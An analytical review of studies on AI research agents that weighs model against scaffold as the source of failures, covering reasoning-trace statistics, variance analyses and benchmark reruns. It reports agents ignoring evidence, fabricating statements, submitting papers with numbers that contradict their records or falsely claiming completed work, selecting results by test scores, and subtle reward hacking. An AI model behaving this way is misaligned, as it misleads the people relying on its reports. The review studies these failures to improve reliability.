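To study how the agents reasoned, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps in a sample of traces as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements, updates or final commitments, and mark which steps referred to each other. They then counted how many traces contained certain patterns:

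| Pattern | Share of traces |
|---|---|
| The agent never updates a belief | 71% |
| The agent obtains evidence and does not use it | 68% |
| The agent states a hypothesis and does not test it | 53% |
| The agent revises a belief after evidence refutes it | 26% |
| The agent tests one hypothesis in several independent ways | 7% |

In one trace, Claude Sonnet 4.5 requested a list of molecules with the right chemical formula and got 20 candidates, including the correct one. It then guessed structures one at a time and never checked the list against its data. In another trace, it simulated the spectrum of its proposed molecule and found a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the experiment showed three. It wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", but still submitted the isopropyl ester as its answer, reasoning that simulations can be wrong.

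The labels seem fairly dependable. On 25 traces, the model agreed with human annotators about 96% of the time, slightly more than the humans agreed with each other. The percentages are harder to interpret. Agents ignored evidence in 82% of traces from the workflow domains, where they did best, and in 60% of those from the domains that required hypotheses, so some of the ignored evidence was probably routine output that needed no response. The 26% is also a share of all traces, including any in which nothing contradicted the agent.

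Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that these habits come from the models, that improving scaffolds alone cannot fix them, and that developers need to train models on the reasoning process itself. They base this on a statistical analysis of success rates and an experiment in which they gave agents part of a successful run.

### How much of the variation is due to the model?

The statistical analysis has two stages. In the first, each model answered questions about every domain, some testing knowledge and others reasoning. *Item response theory*, a method from educational testing, then estimated the models' abilities and the difficulty of the questions together. It assumes that the probability of a correct answer is

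P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance. If a is 1 and ability exceeds difficulty by two units, the chance is 88%.

The second stage predicts how often an agent succeeds at its actual tasks. It models the log-odds of success as the sum of contributions from the model's knowledge and reasoning ability, the scaffold, the domain and its difficulty, the length of the tool descriptions, and the individual task. A contribution that varies more from run to run accounts for more of the explained variance. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of that variance, the domain and its difficulty for 30.1%, the scaffold for 1.5%, and the tool descriptions for 0.1%. Most of the rest came from differences between individual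 tasks.

The result does not depend much on the choice of equation. Across the eight versions tested, the models' abilities accounted for between 31% and 46% of the variance, while the scaffold and two other minor factors together never accounted for more than 4%.

It does depend on which models and scaffolds they compared. Suppose one model succeeds 20% of the time in the first scaffold and 22% in the second, and another model succeeds 60% and 62% of the time. The models differ by 40 points and the scaffolds by 2. With two of each and effects that simply add up, the model's share of the variance is

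40² / (40² + 2²) = 1,600 / 1,604

which is over 99%. Now suppose that the second scaffold adds 30 points instead of 2, so that the rates are 20% and 50% for one model and 60% and 90% for the other. The gap between the models is the same, but their share falls to 1,600 / 2,500, or 64%. The share would also fall if the models were closer together. With 4 points between the models and 2 between the scaffolds, it would be 80%.

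The two scaffolds in the study were very similar. In one, called ReAct, the model writes its reasoning and tool requests as a single text. In the other, it requests tools in a structured format that the developer's interface reads. Neither has a planning stage, a reviewer, a lasting memory or a check on the final answer. When the history grew too long, both cut earlier messages to 100 characters. The models varied more, from a 2024 version of GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 4.5, released more than a year later. Given this selection, one would expect the scaffold's share to be small. Ríos-García and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only minimal scaffolds, so their general conclusion about scaffolds is too strong.

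Even these two scaffolds made a large difference to one model. Averaging the published scores over the 17 combinations of domain and difficulty gives:

| Model | ReAct | Structured tool requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 20% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4% | 32% |

With ReAct, gpt-oss-120b was by far the worst of the three models, but with structured requests it beat GPT-4o, and its score on the catalyst task rose from 0% to 100%. Formatting errors probably explain much of the improvement, since 41% of its traces contained malformed responses, such as ReAct responses with missing tags. The researchers deliberately left out software that repairs such errors.

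The published analysis could not capture this pattern, because none of its eight versions has a term for a scaffold that suits one model better than another. They estimate only the scaffold's average effect, in which the small losses for the other two models partly cancel the large gain for gpt-oss-120b. In the table above, the model accounts for about 77% of the variance, the average effect of the scaffold for 5%, and the pairing of model and scaffold for 18%. The scaffold therefore matters far more than the 1.5% figure suggests, though the model still matters most.

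### Do the reasoning failures survive a change of scaffold?

The variance analysis covers success rates but not how often the models ignored evidence or left claims untested. The percentages for these habits come only from ReAct traces, because ReAct makes the model write out its reasoning. They cannot show whether the habits would persist in another scaffold. The structure of the reasoning was similar in all three models, so switching models did not remove the habits. This is consistent with either a weakness that all current models share or an effect of ReAct.

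Two experts read 773 traces of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o running in two scaffolds, ReAct and structured requests, and marked good and bad behaviour at each step. For most kinds of behaviour, the models differed more than the scaffolds did. Claude's wrong reasoning, for example, was marked 319 times with ReAct and 332 times with structured requests. But for GPT-4o, the experts marked 139 fabricated or unjustified statements with ReAct and 28 with structured requests. These are raw totals, so longer runs may have contributed to the gap, but a fivefold difference suggests that even a small change in the scaffold can affect how often a model makes things up.

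#### Giving agents part of a successful run

If agents fail because they lack good context, a few steps from a successful run should help them. To test this, Ríos-García and colleagues ran each task 15 times and kept the traces of tasks that agents solved in 20% to 80% of attempts. They then started new runs with part of a successful trace already in the history, either the first one or two steps or all but the last one or two. The software repeated every tool call in that part, so the agent continued from a real intermediate state. As a control, the researchers did the same with failed runs.

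In the workflow domains, one or two successful steps were enough to raise the success rate. An agent that had to build a program for predicting material properties still succeeded at least 40% of the time when given steps from a failed run. In molecule identification, ion identification and synthesis planning, agents improved only when they received almost all of a successful run. In molecule and ion identification, the late steps of a failed run cut success to 12% or less.

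This is good evidence that a promising start does not make these models reason well through a difficult problem, but weaker evidence against scaffolds in general. Ríos-García and colleagues describe the injected steps as an extreme form of scaffolding, but a scaffold can also do things that added context cannot, such as blocking an answer until the agent has tested it. The experiment also measured success rates, which may be higher after a nearly complete run only because most of the work was already done.

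The effect of failed runs suggests a use for the scaffold. If wrong conclusions in the history mislead the agent so badly, clearing them out and restarting may help, and that requires software to decide when to do it.

### Newer models in the same scaffold

*Into the Unknown* offers a better test of reliability, because it checked papers against code and logs. Lee and colleagues ran four Claude models in one Anthropic scaffold and two GPT models in one OpenAI scaffold, all on the same 15 problems:

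| Model | Scaffold | Papers that passed on integrity, out of 15 | Integrity items passed | Papers with numbers that contradict the evidence | Papers with false claims of completed work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 0 | 65.3% | 12 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 0 | 59.5% | 14 | 11 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0 | 66.5% | 13 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4 | 90.4% | 5 | 2 |
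| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 6 | 88.7% | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 11 | 97.8% | 0 | 1 |

Within each scaffold, the newest model was much more reliable. The number of passing papers rose from 0 with Claude Opus 4.8 to 4 with Opus 5.5, and from 6 with GPT-5.6 Sol to 11 with GPT-6 Astra. These counts alone are too small to be conclusive. If the four passes were distributed at random among the 30 papers by the two Opus models, all four would go to the newer model about 5% of the time. For the two GPT models, a gap at least this large in Astra's favour would arise by chance about 7% of the time. But the newer models also did better on the share of integrity items and the counts of false statements. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge and might have favoured its own work, although the companies ranked in the same order when Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a Claude model regrade 30 of the submissions.

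The scaffold therefore does not make misreported numbers and false claims inevitable. But a more capable model is not necessarily more reliable. Claude Opus 5 met more of the scientists' requirements than Opus 4.8 (67% of items against 60%) but passed fewer integrity items. Comparisons between the companies are harder to interpret because the GPT models also used a different scaffold.

Lu and colleagues report a related trend in their *Nature* paper. The automated reviewer gave higher ratings to papers that The AI Scientist wrote with newer models. That reviewer judges the finished paper, so the higher ratings may reflect better writing as much as sounder experiments.

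Other failures have persisted after a change of model. Kirgis and colleagues repeated their project on tabular models with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex scaffold instead of Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw. The new agent had the same $3,000 budget and number of days. Whenever it stopped early, the scaffold had another copy of the model review the paper and then restarted the agent with the review.

The GPT agent again ran experiments too small to support its conclusions and made no original contribution. It also managed its budget badly. The Claude agent had left most of its money unspent, whereas the GPT agent spent everything in just over two days and left almost 100 hours unused. Most of the money was gone by the time it began testing its chosen method on a larger scale, and only a few hundred dollars remained for writing the paper. It did improve on the Claude agent by finding and using a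 dataset in which the new data really differed from the old, while the Claude agent had created almost all such differences artificially.

The rerun changed both the model and the scaffold, so it can't separate their effects. But its results make it unlikely that a bug in OpenClaw or a quirk of Claude Opus 4.8 explains the poor research. The requirement to hand in a paper could still explain it.

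The team's early trials also show how much a model and scaffold can depend on each other. GPT-5.3 Codex could not use OpenClaw effectively, so the researchers switched to Claude. They also ran Claude Opus 4.8 with extended reasoning turned off. The agents skimmed the literature and wrote much worse papers, but their main failures, which came from poor judgement, were the same as with it on.

### The same model in a different scaffold

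CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce published results from a paper's code and data. Researchers at Princeton first tested Claude Opus 4.5 on it in their own scaffold, CORE-Agent. Nicholas Carlini then ran the same model in a scaffold based on Claude Code. In December 2025, Sayash Kapoor wrote in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that Carlini's scaffold "drastically outperforms" CORE-Agent, especially after the team corrected a few grading errors. The Princeton researchers spent three days validating the results and declared the benchmark solved.

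On the team's results page, Opus 4.5 scored 78% with the new scaffold, *Claude Code*. Claude Opus 4.1, released three months earlier, scored 42% with the same scaffold, which shows how much the model matters.

Later results make the gain from the scaffold look less certain. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested Opus 4.5 on a revised, 39-task version of the benchmark. The model scored 82.1% both in CORE-Agent, the scaffold that had done badly before, and in OpenCode, another open-source scaffold. Scores on the two versions of the benchmark are not directly comparable, but flawed tasks or grading may have caused part of the original gap.

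The two scaffolds had equal scores but disagreed on 12 of the 39 tasks, with each solving six that the other did not. Picking the best of the tested scaffolds for each task would have let Opus 4.5 solve all 39. Part of that is luck, because the best of several attempts beats a single attempt even when the scaffolds are identical.

The scaffold also changed how the agent worked. Opus 4.5 read images 62% of the time in CORE-Agent, compared with 3% in Claude Code. Agents in the Codex scaffold fixed problems directly 82% of the time, while agents in CORE-Agent did so only 49% of the time and otherwise used workarounds. Scaffolds whose agents fixed more problems directly were also more accurate overall. Workarounds matter for research because implementation drift often starts when an agent replaces a method it could have repaired.

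A poor scaffold can evidently hold a model back, but on some hard tasks, a strong model seems to gain little from improvements to a competent scaffold. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 on 45 hard tasks in several configurations of Claude Code. The normal version solved 35 or 36. Removing the file-editing tools, removing the command line, or using a release from a year earlier left the result between 34 and 37, though the older release changed the cost.

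*ResearchGym* (2026) comes to a similar conclusion about research tasks. It compared Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.5, with Codex, running GPT-5.2-Codex, and found similar overall performance and main obstacles. But results on individual tasks varied widely. The Claude agent completed 100% of one task and 33% of another, whereas the Codex agent completed 17% and 83%. The Claude agent also showed signs of subtle reward hacking. Since the agents used different models as well as different scaffolds, it is impossible to tell whether the scaffold contributed to that.

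#### Scaffolds and reliability

All of these studies measure task success, but a scaffold can make a system more reliable without helping it solve more tasks. For example, it can stop an agent from making a false claim, even if the agent then has nothing to report.

Experiments that kept the model unchanged and measured reliability directly found larger effects. Access to published papers stopped the system in *Closing the Empirical Loop* from inventing references. Wang, Zhang and colleagues added a list of constraints to the agent's summary, which made a model far more likely to respect them. But each experiment covers one component and one narrow failure, and a paper with correct references can still report false results.

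Wang, Xie and colleagues, who developed Sibyl, argue more generally that the scaffold matters because a lesson stored in a file cannot help an agent that never receives it, however good the model is. That is true, but it applies only when information doesn't reach the agent. In the traces that Ríos-García and colleagues examined, agents often ignored evidence they already had.

Improving a scaffold is also a research problem, and agents are not yet good at it. After their early trials, Kirgis and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5 the logs and asked it to revise the scaffold to prevent the failures from recurring. It showed the same poor judgement it was supposed to fix, making sweeping changes based on a single example and replacing rules without a clear reason. None of the changes seemed to solve the main problems.

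### More attempts and more time

Restarting an agent is one of the simplest changes to a scaffold. The scaffold in Lee and colleagues' *Into the Unknown* restarted an agent up to five times, but stopped as soon as the agent judged its own work complete.

Even with restarts, 114 of the 135 submissions failed on integrity. This is unsurprising because agents were usually too lenient when they checked their own work. An agent with an incomplete checklist could restart, consult the same checklist and stop again. Lee and colleagues did not run the agents without restarts, so the restarts may have helped somewhat.

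Agents that worked longer did not produce better papers either. The agent on DeepSeek V4 Pro had the longest median run, at 19.5 hours, and passed about 65% of the integrity items. The agent on GPT-5.6 Sol had the shortest, at 2.9 hours, and passed 89%. When two agents worked on the same problem, the slower one passed fewer integrity items in about two thirds of the pairs, excluding ties (*Somers' D* = −0.31, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relation).

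The slow agents mostly ran on weaker models, so this does not mean that extra time does harm. When each agent is compared only with itself, the relation almost vanishes (−0.02, confidence interval −0.20 to 0.18). Step counts are even less informative because every scaffold counts steps differently. The median was 261 steps for DeepSeek's agent and 4,409 for Kimi's.

The rerun by Kirgis and colleagues combined restarts with a separate reviewer that did not just accept the agent's claim that its work was good. The reviewer rejected the drafts, apparently correctly, but the agent still did not produce a good paper. An outside check can prevent a system from presenting bad work as finished, but the agent needs other abilities to improve the work.

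### Which change would remove which failure?

The cause of a failure and its remedy can lie in different places. The tendency to rely on prior knowledge about genes instead of the data, for example, comes from the model, but Zhang and Li greatly reduced it by replacing the gene names with codes, which a scaffold could do automatically. The table therefore sorts the failures by the change that is most likely to remove them:

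| Failure | Most promising change | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing results by their test scores | Scaffold: hide the scores until the choice is final | Strong |
| Inventing references | Scaffold: supply the papers and check every reference | Good, from one system |
| Losing rules and decisions | Both: better summaries, and a list that the scaffold always restores | Good for rules, weak for decisions |
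| Reporting numbers that contradict the records | Both: a newer model, and automatic insertion of results | Good for the model, untested for the scaffold |
| Replacing the planned method | Both: a model that repairs its code, and approval for major changes | Weak |
| Relying on prior knowledge instead of data | Model, though the scaffold can sometimes hide the names | Good, on short tasks |
| Ignoring evidence and leaving claims untested | Model | Moderate |
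| Persisting with a failing approach | Unknown | No tested change has worked |

Choosing results by their test scores is the clearest case of a design fault. A better judge might ignore the scores, but the scaffolds that Luo and colleagues tested don't need to show it the scores at all. Developers would also have to keep the scores out of any files the agent can open.

Both the model and the scaffold affect memory loss. In experiments by Salle and colleagues, some models lost far more rules than others in the same scaffold, so a better model helps. The scaffold can also protect the original instructions by restoring them each time.

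Errors in the papers' numbers are harder to attribute to either the model or the scaffold alone. Newer models reported results far more accurately in the same scaffold, so the model clearly matters. But a program that copies each result from the right file would remove many opportunities for error with any model. A scaffold that accepts incomplete results might also make agents less likely to invent data when a simulation fails, though Qiu and colleagues did not test this.

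When an agent ignores evidence, the fault seems to lie more with the model than with the scaffold. The evidence was in the context, and the agent sometimes described it correctly, but it then acted as if it had not seen it. A scaffold could require a test for every hypothesis and a response to every contradiction, but the quality of the response would still depend on the model. For example, the agent that submitted the isopropyl ester responded to the contradiction by explaining it away.

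Changing the model or the scaffold has so far not stopped agents from persisting with a failing approach. The problem remained despite the option of a clean restart, a minimum time for exploration, critical reviews, an extra day, and a rerun with another model and scaffold. A scaffold could force a restart after several rejections, which Kirgis and colleagues did not try, but the agent would still have to decide whether its first idea was wrong or had only been tested poorly.
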